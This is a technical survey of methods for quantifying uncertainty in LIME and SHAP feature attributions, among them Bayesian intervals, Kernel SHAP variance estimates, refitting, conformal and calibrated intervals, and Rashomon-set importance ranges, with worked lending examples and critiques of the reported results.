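Slack and colleagues describe W as the width of the whole interval, but their derivation sets W/1.96 equal to one standard deviation, which makes W the distance from the centre to either end. With W = 0.1, an interval around 0.20 would run from 0.10 to 0.30. An analyst who wants the whole interval to span 0.1 has to enter 0.05, which requires 515 additional perturbations rather than 54.

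Their description of s² can mislead readers in a similar way. They call it a sum of squared errors, but their definition divides the sum by the number of perturbations. Entering the undivided sum, which is 5 in this example, would give an answer of more than 15,000.

The formula does not specify how narrow the intervals need to be. If two features have attributions 0.01 apart, separating their intervals requires W = 0.005, which in this example takes about 61,000 more perturbations. Separating the intervals in an explanation like Alice's, which has several nearly equal attributions, could therefore take many perturbations.

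Slack and colleagues tested the formula on 100 images of the digit 4 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Starting from 200 perturbations, they ran the number of perturbations the formula predicted and found that the resulting interval widths were close to those they had requested. The required number ranged across images from 200 to 5,000 for the widest intervals and from 200 to 20,000 for narrower ones, so no fixed number would have suited every image.

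### Choosing the perturbations

The same posterior can guide which perturbations to send to the model. In focused sampling, BayesLIME starts with a small random batch and then generates a pool of candidates. For each candidate it calculates the predictive variance, which measures how unsure the current fit is about the model's output there:

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat y(z)) = (z^{\top} V z + 1)\,s^2\,\frac{N}{N-2}$$

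Focused sampling draws the next batch from the pool, favouring candidates with high variance, then runs the model on that batch and refits. On photographs of French bulldogs, it needed about 300 model runs to come within a set distance of a reference explanation, while random sampling needed more than 450.

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, point out that this rule ignores how close a candidate is to the input, so it can use model runs on distant perturbations that have little weight in the regression. Their method, EAGLE, multiplies zᵀVz by the weight π(z) and picks the candidates with the highest scores. It shrank the posterior as much with 310 to 390 perturbations as BayesLIME did with 500. This comparison is of interval size, and smaller intervals are an improvement only if their coverage remains adequate.

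Focused sampling also adds computing time. With 500 perturbations on the COMPAS data, an explanation took 0.11 seconds with LIME, 8.2 seconds with EAGLE and 14.6 seconds with BayesLIME. Focused sampling is therefore worthwhile mainly when each run of the model is slow or expensive.

### Coverage, stability and the masking study

To test coverage, Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and checked how often they contained the values from a run with 10,000. They used random forests for the tabular data and neural networks for the images.

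| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, four classes | 91.4% to 94.8% | 89.2% to 94.6% |
| MNIST, seven digits | 95.2% to 97.2% | 90.1% to 98.4% |

Slack and colleagues call both methods well calibrated, which is fair for BayesLIME, but BayesSHAP was less reliable. The paper's text gives BayesSHAP's coverage as 89.2% to 98.4%, but its table shows 87.9% for COMPAS, which means the intervals missed 12.1% of the time, more than twice the intended 5%. Coverage was below 90% on four of the 13 datasets and image classes, including both tabular datasets, which are closest to the lending and court decisions that motivate the method.

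The reference values came from the same method with more perturbations, so the test shows whether the intervals capture sampling error, not whether LIME or SHAP describes the model well. In a separate simulation with a function made of four linear pieces with known slopes, estimates with narrower intervals tended to be closer to the true slopes.

A poorly chosen prior can make the intervals too narrow or too wide. On images of the digit 4, a prior with the weight of 100 perturbations and an assumed error of almost zero cut coverage to 72.2%. Priors with the same weight but a large assumed error made the intervals so wide that they contained the reference value every time. Slack and colleagues recommend setting the prior's parameters near zero, which avoids both problems.

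In their best-known result, the Bayesian methods were on average 53% more stable than LIME and SHAP, though the difference was not statistically significant for BayesSHAP on German Credit. Stability here means that similar inputs get similar explanations, not that repeated runs on one input agree. The gain probably comes from focused sampling, which the team used for both Bayesian methods, because the Bayesian formula alone does not change the central estimates.

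Chugh and colleagues tested agreement between repeated runs and found little benefit from BayesLIME on tabular data. They measured the overlap between the top five features from different runs, where 1 means identical sets. BayesLIME scored 0.770 on COMPAS and 0.631 on German Credit, compared with 0.772 and 0.645 for LIME. It did somewhat better than LIME on images. EAGLE scored 0.802 and 0.775 on the two tabular datasets, so its top five features still changed between runs.

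Slack and colleagues also ran a study with 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science. They took 15 MNIST images that the network had classified correctly and generated explanations for each, using from about 3 to 3,000 perturbations. For BayesLIME they kept the explanation with the best P(ε = 0), and for LIME the one with the best fidelity, an ordinary measure of fit. They then masked the regions ranked highest in the chosen explanation and asked participants to guess the digit. If the explanation is good, the mask should hide the most informative strokes and cause more mistakes. Participants were wrong 25.7% of the time with LIME's masks and 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME's.

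The study tests whether P(ε = 0) is a better way than fidelity to choose among explanations. Participants saw masked digits and no intervals, so it does not test whether people understand uncertainty in an explanation or use it well. The reported statistics are also inconsistent. With the stated standard error of 0.003 for each group, the gap between the groups would be almost 12 standard errors, but the stated p-value of 0.028 corresponds to about two.

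### What the interval leaves out

A BayesSHAP interval for Alice would hold the background data and the definition of a contribution fixed, as well as the trained classifier. By default, Kernel SHAP averages over a fixed set of reference rows, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this assumes features vary independently. If income and savings move together, some of the filled-in applicants will be unrealistic, and using more subsets will only make the average that includes them more precise.

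An interval computed with one fixed set of 100 background rows also omits the noise from sampling those rows, which caused much of the explainer's variation in the repeated runs by Hwang and colleagues. The interval includes this noise only if the software draws a new row for each perturbation, because differences between rows then add to the fitting errors.

Slack and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. If the model is highly non-linear near the input, a linear explanation may not describe it accurately, however certain the coefficients are. The Bayesian versions are also probably vulnerable to the same manipulation as LIME and SHAP if they use the same perturbations. In an attack that Slack and others published earlier, a discriminatory model detects these artificial inputs and gives harmless outputs for them. A lender using such a model could show an auditor narrow intervals around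 attributions that do not reflect how it treats real applicants.

### Variance estimates for Kernel SHAP

Covert and Lee estimate the sampling error of Kernel SHAP without treating the misses as noise. Kernel SHAP calculates two averages from its sample of subsets. One records how often each pair of features appears together, and the other combines the model's outputs with the features present. The first depends only on how the software draws subsets, so it has an exact value that the software can calculate in advance. Using that value gives an unbiased estimator whose covariance follows from standard theory:

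$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar\beta_n) = \frac{1}{n}\,C\,\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(Z\,v(Z)\bigr)\,C^{\top}$$

Here n is the number of sampled subsets, Z is a random subset written as ones and zeros, v(Z) is the model's average output with those features known, and C is a matrix the software calculates from the exact average. With enough subsets, the estimates are approximately normal, which gives a confidence interval even if the features interact.

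The unbiased version is much less efficient. To reach the same accuracy as ordinary Kernel SHAP, it needed about 30 times as many subsets on a census dataset and about 1,270 times as many on German Credit. The ordinary version had almost no bias, so Covert and Lee recommend it and estimate its variance in another way. They split the sample into batches, compute an attribution from each, and scale down the spread between batches. For a feature whose attribution has the standard deviation SD_batch across batches of m subsets, the standard deviation of the final estimate from all n subsets is

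$$\text{SD}_{\text{final}} \approx \text{SD}_{\text{batch}}\,\sqrt{m/n}$$

If 2,000 subsets form 20 batches of 100, and the attribution for debt has a standard deviation of 0.09 across batches, the standard deviation of the final estimate is about 0.09/√20 = 0.02. The 95% interval extends about 0.04 on either side of the estimate. This adds negligible computation because the software needs those model outputs anyway. Dividing by √20 assumes that variance falls in proportion to 1/n, which Covert and Lee observed in their experiments but could not prove for the ordinary version.

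They also suggest stopping sampling once the largest standard deviation is below a set share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. At 1%, if the attributions span 0.30, sampling stops once the largest standard deviation is below 0.003. Two features whose attributions differ by 0.002 could still swap ranks in the next run, so an analyst who needs a ranking also has to check the gaps between adjacent features.

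Pairing each subset with its complement cut the number of samples by a factor of nine on average. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) reduces the variance further by blending each new batch into a running estimate, and stops when the variance is low enough. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*, avoids drawing the same subset twice and proposes two bootstrap estimates of the remaining variance. Sampling without replacement suits this problem because the number of subsets is finite, and the uncertainty should disappear once the sample contains them all.

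*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) compares these intervals directly. Brom and Weigang explained how classifiers sorted short requests, such as a question about the time difference between California and New York. Each request had at most eight features, which were single words or, in longer requests, groups of words. They could therefore run the model on every subset of the features, at most 256, and compute exact Shapley values as the reference. With full-precision outputs, 90% intervals from unbiased Kernel SHAP covered the exact values 90.8% of the time with five features and 89.6% with eight.

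When Brom and Weigang rounded the probabilities to two decimals, as one commercial service does, coverage fell to 59.2% for requests in Portuguese and 63.2% for those in English. BayesSHAP's coverage was 30.7% and 33.3%, but these figures do not show how much of its shortfall was due to the rounding. The general drop in coverage is easier to explain. A probability reported as 1.00 may be anything from 0.995 upwards, and sampling more subsets does not recover the lost digits. On the log-odds scale that Brom and Weigang used for their attributions, this range has no upper limit.

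Brom and Weigang could still draw some firm conclusions from the commercial service's rounded outputs. For each word, they calculated the lowest and highest effect its removal could have had, given the rounding. In 60% to 70% of decisions, at least one word certainly supported the choice, but they could identify the most important word in only 17% to 21%.

Inputs this short need neither kind of interval when the outputs have full precision. Computing the exact values took a median of 64 model runs, while sampled Kernel SHAP took 514. An analyst with eight features or fewer should usually run the model on every subset of features and use intervals only for larger problems.

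### Uncertainty near a complicated decision boundary

Hill, Masoomi and colleagues argue in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) that an explanation can be fragile even when it has no sampling error. They imagine two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who receive the same diagnosis. If the boundary between diagnoses curves sharply nearby, the most important feature may be cholesterol for one patient and sodium for the other. Each explanation may be accurate for its own patient, but a doctor can learn little from either about similar people.

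Their method, GPEC, measures this fragility with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points. The software first samples points on the decision boundary and measures the distance between them along the boundary. A twisting boundary makes that distance longer than the straight line. Two inputs count as similar if the boundary points near them are close in this sense:

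$$k(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\exp(-\lambda\, d(m, m'))\bigr]$$

Here m and m' are boundary points drawn mainly from near x and x', d is the distance along the boundary, and λ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. GPEC then uses the explanations of N known inputs to estimate how uncertain the explanation of a new input x* is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x^*) = k(x^*, x^*) - k_*^{\top}\,(K + \operatorname{diag}(\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_N^2))^{-1}\,k_*$$

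The vector k_* holds the similarities between x* and the known inputs, and K holds the similarities among the known inputs. The subtracted term is the reduction in variance at x* due to the known explanations. It is small when no known input is similar to x*, so the variance stays high. The terms σ₁² to σ_N² are the known explanations' sampling variances, which can come from BayesSHAP or repeated runs. GPEC therefore combines both kinds of uncertainty and can also show them separately.

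On an artificial dataset with a boundary that oscillates in the middle, GPEC's uncertainty was highest there, while BayesLIME's and BayesSHAP's was nearly uniform. Hill and colleagues then trained increasingly simple models on real data. On German Credit, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.665 to 0.250 as the models became simpler, while BayesSHAP's fell only from 0.019 to 0.018. On the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, BayesLIME's and BayesSHAP's uncertainty also fell.

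These results confirm that GPEC responds to the complexity it was designed to detect. They do not test coverage, and a high value does not mean that the attribution is wrong. The flat results for BayesSHAP are not a failure, because its intervals measure sampling error, which need not be larger near a twisting boundary. If a borrower's exact Shapley values are known, a suitable sampling interval has zero width, but the GPEC value could still be high, indicating that a slightly different borrower might get different reasons.

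GPEC is fast once the boundary sample exists. Estimating uncertainty for 100 people in a census dataset took 0.11 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for BayesSHAP, although GPEC's time excludes the preparation. Finding points on the boundary is difficult, and a rough or biased sample would distort the results. The current version works only for classifiers, so a lender could use it with a model that approves or refuses loans, but not with one that predicts the size of a loss.

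In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculate another kind of interval, which shows how far a Shapley value could move if a few extra unlabelled cases landed in the leaves of a decision tree or random forest. More perturbations would not narrow this interval, because it describes how much the explanation depends on the data behind the model.

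## Refitting the model to measure variance and coverage

A BayesSHAP interval cannot show whether a classifier trained on a slightly different set of past borrowers would have refused Alice for the same reasons. To find out, an analyst has to train more classifiers and explain each one:

1. Resample the training data, change the random seed, or do both.
2. Refit the model with the same settings.
3. Compute the attribution for the same input, with the same background data and explanation method.
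4. Repeat, then summarise each feature's attributions by their mean and spread.

Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, use the variance as the measure of spread. Write B for the set of refitted models and φ_i(f, x) for the attribution that feature i receives when model f predicts for input x. The variance is then

$$s_i(B, x) = \operatorname{Var}_{f \in B}\bigl[\phi_i(f, x)\bigr]$$

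The result depends on how the analyst resamples. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct records in the original dataset. Shaikhina and colleagues trained each model on a random subset instead. Small subsets exaggerate the spread of the attributions because each model is trained on less data, while subsets close to the full dataset overlap so much that the models hardly differ. For a simple average, random halves of the data give the right spread, but no such rule exists for the attributions of a neural network. In Shaikhina and colleagues' experiments, the size of the subsets affected the variance more than the number of models did, and using more than 60 models changed little.

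The explainer's sampling error also adds to the variance. For boosted trees on a census dataset, the average variance across refits was 0.00007 with exact Shapley values and 0.00019 with Kernel SHAP. If sampling is the only difference, it caused nearly two thirds of the Kernel SHAP variance. An analyst who cannot compute exact values can run the explainer several times on each model and subtract the average within-model variance from the total.

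### Explaining the average of several models

Suppose the lender deploys an ensemble that averages the predicted probabilities of its refitted models. For any subset S of known features, the ensemble's average output is the mean of the individual models' average outputs:

$$v_{\text{ens}}(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{f \in B} v_f(S)$$

The weights in the Shapley formula are the same for every model, so the averaging carries through to the attributions:

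$$\phi_i(f_{\text{ens}}, x) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{f \in B} \phi_i(f, x)$$

Shaikhina and colleagues proved this result and found that the two sides agreed to five decimal places for ensembles of 10 to 100 neural networks. The result also holds for LIME's coefficients, which are a linear function of the model's outputs, as long as every model receives the same perturbations, weights and features.

The mean attribution is therefore an exact explanation of the ensemble, but not of its individual members. This does not hold for ensembles that count votes or for summaries that discard the sign. If income's attribution is +0.20 in one model and −0.20 in another, the ensemble's attribution is zero, but the average size of the two attributions is 0.20.

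### Inputs on which the models disagree

Shaikhina and colleagues refitted models to test whether explanations vary more when predictions do. They trained boosted trees and neural networks on census, COMPAS and breast cancer data, changing only the initial state and the training subset between fits. They compared ordinary inputs with those on which the models' predictions varied unusually widely or had unusually low confidence. They call the second group "out-of-distribution", although they selected it by the models' predictions, not by its distance from the training data.

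The table gives the average variance of the attributions on the census data, in thousandths.

| Explanation method | Model | Ordinary inputs | Uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Boosted trees | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| TreeSHAP | Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Kernel SHAP | Boosted trees | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | Neural networks | 20.0 | 46.5 |
| SmoothGrad | Neural networks | 20.4 | 20.0 |

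TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for tree models, and SmoothGrad averages gradient-based attributions over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad's variance rose on two of the three datasets, but not on the census data.

For Shapley values, part of the increase in variance follows from how they are calculated. The attributions sum to the gap between the prediction and the average output, so if the prediction changes from model to model while the average stays the same, at least some attributions must change too. The experiment measured the size of the increase, which was more than fivefold for exact Shapley values.

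Other measures of quality changed much less. One of them, faithfulness, is the correlation between a feature's attribution and the change in the prediction when that feature is hidden. It was close to zero for both groups, so it cannot show that explanations are worse for uncertain inputs. The evidence for the paper's claim that explanations "fail" on these inputs is weaker than the evidence for the practical advice to report an explanation's uncertainty.

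The study grew out of a real case at a motor insurer. A data scientist, whom the paper calls Grace, had several random forests of similar accuracy. For some drivers, SHAP showed past accidents lowering the predicted risk of a claim. Grace and a colleague found this implausible and discarded every model that used driving history. The replacement did equally well in cross-validation but classed more new customers as low risk, and Grace withdrew it before the true outcomes were known. Refitting could have shown her whether the odd sign was stable across training runs.

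### Comparing features within each refit

An analyst comparing two features should look at the difference between their attributions in each refit. In an invented example, a lender refits a model five times and explains the same prediction each time.

| Refit | Feature A | Feature B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
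| 5 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.019 |

A ranks above B in every refit, and a band of two standard deviations around the mean difference runs from about 0.04 to 0.12. The same kind of band runs from about 0.07 to 0.41 for A alone and from about 0.01 to 0.31 for B alone. If a chart showed only these two bands, they would overlap for most of their length, and a reader would probably conclude that the order is uncertain.

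The bars mislead because the two attributions rise and fall together. The variance of a difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B)$$

In thousandths, the variance of the difference is 7.4 + 6.0 − 13.0, or about 0.4. Separate error bars omit the covariance, which here cancels nearly all of the variance. If the two features had the same spreads but varied independently, the band for the difference would run from about −0.15 to 0.31, and their order would be in doubt. An analyst therefore has to keep both features' results from each refit together, because nobody can recover the covariance from two published bars.

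Five refits illustrate the arithmetic but do not establish a 95% interval. If the two features were equally likely to lead in each refit, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that one of them would lead in all five. A sixth difference is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the six, so it has a 1 in 3 chance of falling outside the range of the first five. The lender would need 39 refits for the range to have a 95% chance of containing the next result. Even then, the range would only predict the result of another refit, which may differ from the truth.

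### Refits that agree on a wrong answer

If the target quantity is φ* and the estimate is φ̂, the average squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi - \phi^*)^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi] - \phi^*\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)$$

Refitting estimates the variance but not the squared bias, which is the square of the error that remains after averaging over many training samples. If every refit makes the same error, the spread across refits does not reveal it.

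In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) show this with a simple simulation. The outcome depends only on the first of three features, plus noise, but the second feature is almost a copy of the first. They drew 100 subsamples, fitted a linear model to each and computed every feature's mean absolute Shapley value. The fitted models consistently underestimated the importance of the first feature.

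Ridge regression, which they used in a larger test on similar data, shows how this can happen. It minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. When two features are nearly identical, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 predict almost as well as weights of 1 and 0, but their sum of squares is 0.5 instead of 1, so the penalty favours sharing the weight. Every refit has the same penalty, so if the true weights are 1 and 0, each refit tends to give the first feature too little weight and its near-copy too much.

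Marx and colleagues propose three intervals for a feature's importance in the true relationship between the features and the outcome. All three assume that the chosen class of models contains that relationship.

The frequentist interval uses a bound from learning theory. With 95% probability, every model's average loss on the data lies within some margin of its loss over the whole population. The data may understate the best-fitting model's loss by up to that margin and overstate the true model's loss by as much, so the true model's loss on the data is at most two margins above the lowest. The models within this limit form a Rashomon set whose tolerance comes from sampling theory, and the analyst searches this set for the lowest and highest importance.

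For the Bayesian interval, the analyst chooses a prior over models, draws models from the posterior, computes the feature's importance in each, and leaves out the most extreme values at each end. The draws have to be exact, which takes too much computation for most neural networks.

The conformal interval needs only the prior, because it measures the method's error on simulated data where the truth is known:

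1. Draw a model from the prior and compute its importances, which serve as the truth.
2. Use this model to generate new outcomes for the real inputs.
3. Train a model on these outcomes, compute its importances and record the gap from the truth.
4. Repeat, say 100 times, and take the 96th smallest gap.
5. Extend the interval by this amount on either side of the importance in the model trained on the real data.

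The recorded gaps include bias because each is the difference between an estimate and a known true value. In the larger test, Marx and colleagues drew 100 sets of true weights and generated 100 records from each. They aimed for 95% coverage.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across refits | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 |

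The interval based on the spread across refits failed to contain the true value about half the time. The frequentist interval always contained it, but was too wide to rule out much, because the theory has to allow for the worst possible data. The other two methods came close to the target coverage with intervals about a quarter as wide as the frequentist one.

The narrower intervals depend on a suitable prior. When the true weights averaged one and the prior assumed an average of zero, the Bayesian coverage fell to 75.1%. The conformal coverage rose to 98.7%, but its guarantee holds only on average over models drawn from the prior, so it does not apply if the prior is wrong. A prior is hard to choose for a neural network because the individual weights have no obvious meaning.

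The conclusions also varied when the team applied the conformal method to real data. For fuel consumption, engine displacement, horsepower and car weight had high importance with little uncertainty. On a protein dataset, the intervals supported almost no conclusions about which features mattered more, possibly because competing models rely on different features.

### Mean absolute SHAP near zero

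Software usually turns SHAP values into global importance by averaging their absolute values over many people. This average is hard to estimate for a feature with little or no effect. Suppose shoe size has no effect on default, so its true attribution is zero for every borrower. A fitted model will still pick up noise, giving perhaps +0.02 to half the borrowers and −0.02 to the rest. The absolute values then average to 0.02, even though the signed values average to zero. Every refit gives a positive number, so a bootstrap interval may exclude the correct value of zero.

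Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive a confidence interval that deals with this problem. Their target is the mean absolute SHAP value of the true regression function, the average outcome for people with given features. The usual way to remove bias is to calculate how errors in the fitted functions change the estimate and subtract that effect. It requires a smooth formula, and the absolute value has a corner at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace it with

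$$|u| \;\longrightarrow\; |u|\tanh(\beta |u|)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. With β = 50, an attribution of 0.20 stays at 0.20, one of 0.02 becomes 0.015, and one of 0.002 becomes 0.0002. This removes the corner and leaves large attributions almost unchanged.

Once the corner is removed, the analyst can add two corrections, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the estimated regression function. The analyst fits these functions on one part of the data and computes the interval on another. The interval is the corrected average plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors.

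The smoothing parameter β has to grow with the number of records, n. If it grows too slowly, the smoothed average stays too far from the real one. If it grows as fast as √n, the function becomes so sharp near zero that errors in the fitted functions matter again. The right rate between these limits depends on how many people have attributions close to zero.

When a feature is completely irrelevant, the leading term in the estimate's variance is zero, so the usual normal approximation fails and an interval based on the estimated variance may be too narrow. Whitehouse and colleagues set a minimum for the variance, which keeps the interval valid but sometimes makes it wider than necessary. Their formula uses the symbol for the smaller of two numbers, which would impose a maximum, but the accompanying text makes clear that they mean a minimum.

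The coverage guarantee applies as the dataset grows without limit, and requires the fitted functions to improve quickly enough. The paper's experiments measure the error of the estimated SHAP values, but not how often the intervals contain the true values. A lender with a few hundred records therefore has no evidence that a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value 95% of the time.

### Intervals from calibrated predictions

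Calibrated Explanations starts from a different source of uncertainty, which is whether the model's probabilities match real frequencies. If a lender's model gives each of 100 borrowers a 20% risk of default, about 20 of them should default. *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) describes how the method corrects a classifier's probabilities and extends the method to numerical predictions.

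For a classifier, the analyst sets aside some records with known outcomes. To calibrate the prediction for a new applicant, the software adds her to these records as a non-defaulter and fits a curve that converts model scores into observed frequencies. It then repeats the fit with her as a defaulter. The two curves give a lower and an upper probability, P_l and P_h. She must turn out to be one or the other, so one of the two fits includes her correct outcome. The software combines them into a single estimate:

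$$P = \frac{P_h}{1 - P_l + P_h}$$

To find a feature's weight, the software changes the feature to other values, calibrates each new prediction and subtracts the average of these calibrated predictions from P. Suppose an applicant's calibrated probability of default is between 0.74 and 0.78, which gives P = 0.75. If her savings were higher, the interval would be 0.45 to 0.55 and the single estimate would be 0.50. Her actual savings then have a weight of 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, with an interval from 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20 to 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30.

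Löfström and colleagues state their guarantee for the interval around the prediction. It requires exchangeable data, meaning that the new case and the calibration records could equally well have arrived in any order. The guarantee does not extend to the feature weights, because the altered applicants are artificial and some may combine savings and income in ways that no real borrower does. The interval for a weight also treats 0.75 as exact, although the method gives a range of 0.74 to 0.78.

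The interval from Calibrated Explanations also does not include variation from retraining, because the method calibrates one fitted model. A lender could use it to show that a weight is uncertain because few comparable borrowers have known outcomes. The lender would still have to train a new model to find out whether it would give savings a similar weight.

Conformal intervals can also be calculated for whole sources of data, such as a brain scan or a set of blood tests. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) treat each source as one player in the Shapley calculation. They train a predictor for every combination of sources on half the data. On the other half, they calculate how much each source reduces the prediction error for each person, then use the results to estimate a range for that reduction in a new person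 with similar data.

Such a range could help a clinic decide whether a scan is worth ordering, but it measures the scan's contribution to accuracy, while SHAP measures its effect on the prediction. A scan that changes a prediction a great deal but makes it less accurate would have large SHAP values and a negative contribution to accuracy. The coverage guarantee is conditional on the person's data, up to an error that depends on how heavily the method smooths its estimates. It also treats the trained predictors as fixed, so the interval omits variation from retraining.

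### Ranking features by their stability

Refitting is especially useful when a dataset has many more features than records. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with data on 72 leukaemia patients and 7,129 measurements of gene activity. They split the data into training and test sets in three ways and fitted a model to each training set. All three models classified the test patients perfectly, but the three genes with the highest SHAP importance differed between models. A laboratory using these rankings to choose genes for costly follow-up tests might therefore have chosen different genes depending on the split.

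Their method draws bootstrap samples, refits the model on each and computes SHAP values for the records left out of that sample. For each feature j, it adds up the absolute SHAP values over these records, then combines the totals from all the refits into a score:

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

Here P_0j is the share of refits in which the feature's total is zero, m_j is the median of the other totals, and s_j is the standard deviation over all refits. The fraction equals m_j multiplied by m_j/s_j, so features that are both important and stable score higher. Suppose two features are active in every refit. One with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 24.

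Xiang and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with 600 records and 1,000 features, of which only 10 carried information about the outcome. The table shows how well each method found these 10.

| Method | Informative features in the top 12 | Rank of the lowest informative feature |
|---|---|---|
| RoSHAP, 1,000 refits | 8 | 85 |
| RoSHAP, 10 refits | 8 | 317 |
| SHAP, one run | 5 | 670 |
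| LIME, one run | 6 | 999 |

According to the paper's text, SHAP placed only four features in the top 12, but the table of ranks shows five. Ten refits found the strongest features as well as 1,000 did, with about a hundredth of the computation. The extra refits mainly helped with weak features, which many individual models don't use.

The single SHAP run may be an unusually poor benchmark, because it gave the most informative feature a score of zero, which did not happen in any of the 1,000 refits. An average over many single runs would be a fairer comparison. Nobody knows which features are truly important in real data, so Xiang and colleagues checked how well a model predicts with only the selected features. RoSHAP did well on the leukaemia data, but all the methods performed about equally on a dataset of molecules.

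To justify using few refits, the paper proves that a feature's total is approximately normal when there are many records, assuming that the attributions for different records vary independently. But these attributions all come from the same refitted model, and a model that relies more heavily on a feature tends to raise its attributions for many people at once. The simulated totals still looked roughly normal for two of the three features that the paper plots. For the leukaemia data, the paper reports that the conditions for normality did not hold and estimates the distribution directly from 500 refits.

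RoSHAP measures the spread and then compresses it into a single number. The features in the invented example score 50 and 24, but the second has the higher median, which the scores alone do not show. Reporting P_0j, m_j and s_j next to the score would let readers see whether a feature ranks low because it is weak, unstable or often unused. The score also cannot correct bias, and bias may raise it. If ridge regression always shares weight with a redundant copy of a feature, the copy will look stable and score higher.

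### Cheaper substitutes for refitting

Training a large model dozens of times can take too much compute, so some methods refit a smaller model instead. CXPlain, which Patrick Schwab and Walter Karlen introduced in 2019, trains a second model to explain the first. It masks each feature in turn, records how much the first model's error increases, and trains the explanation model to predict these effects from the input. Training several explanation models on bootstrap samples gives a spread for each attribution. *φ-Table* resamples a linear summary of a fixed model in a similar way. Neither procedure retrains the original model, so the spread measures uncertainty in the explanation of that model but not how much the model itself might change if it were retrained.

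For decision trees, Zhu and colleagues' interval-valued SHAP requires no refitting. A tree sends each person to a leaf and predicts the share of training records there that belong to the class of interest. If 20 of the 60 records in a leaf are defaulters, the prediction is 20/60. One more record with an unknown outcome would change it to either 20/61 or 21/61. The analyst chooses how many such records to add, and the algorithm places them in the leaves where they would change the attribution most.

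This calculation is fast because a Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell} a_{i\ell}\, w_\ell$$

Here w_ℓ is the prediction in leaf ℓ. The coefficient a_iℓ depends on the tree's structure, the person and the background data, all of which stay fixed. The algorithm therefore only needs to compute how far the leaf predictions can move. It cannot show what would happen if new data made the tree split on a different feature, which is often the larger change when a tree is retrained.

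In one example, a tree predicts that a patient does not have diabetes. With two added records, the size of the attribution ranges from 0.133 to 0.141 for blood glucose and from 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the order of the two is ambiguous because the ranges overlap. As in the five-refit example, overlap alone does not show that the order is ambiguous, because the lowest value for glucose and the highest for body mass index may require different leaf predictions, which cannot both hold at once. They recommend calculating the range of the difference, which is also a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, but leave detailed study of this approach to future work.

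Zhu and colleagues also compared their intervals with 100 bootstrap refits on four datasets. For each person, they ranked the features by interval width and by the range of attributions across the refits. The rank correlation was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests. The intervals are therefore a fair guide to which attributions are most sensitive to retraining in a forest, but a much weaker one in a single tree.

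These correlations do not measure coverage, because intervals that were ten times too narrow for every feature could still rank the features perfectly. Adding three records instead of one widens the intervals but changed the correlations by at most 0.01. Some of the agreement may also come from features that the model hardly uses, since their attributions stay close to zero under both methods. A lender could use these intervals to decide which explanations to check first, then refit the forest for those cases to see how much the attributions change.

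## Importance ranges across near-equally accurate models

A lender that refits a model 100 times sees only the kinds of model its training software tends to produce. Other models that rely on different features could predict default just as well but never appear among the refits. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, measured how much such sampling misses. On a small benchmark dataset called Monk2, their search took 46 seconds to find about 100 million decision trees that scored within 10% of the best one. A Bayesian sampler found 488 distinct trees in the same time, and methods that refit trees on subsets of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods were outside the 10% limit.

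An analyst has to search directly for good models to find out how much they can differ. The result is usually a range for each feature, from the lowest to the highest importance it has in any good model.

### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues start from a class of models F, such as all linear models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose average loss L is at most ε above the reference model's:

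$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

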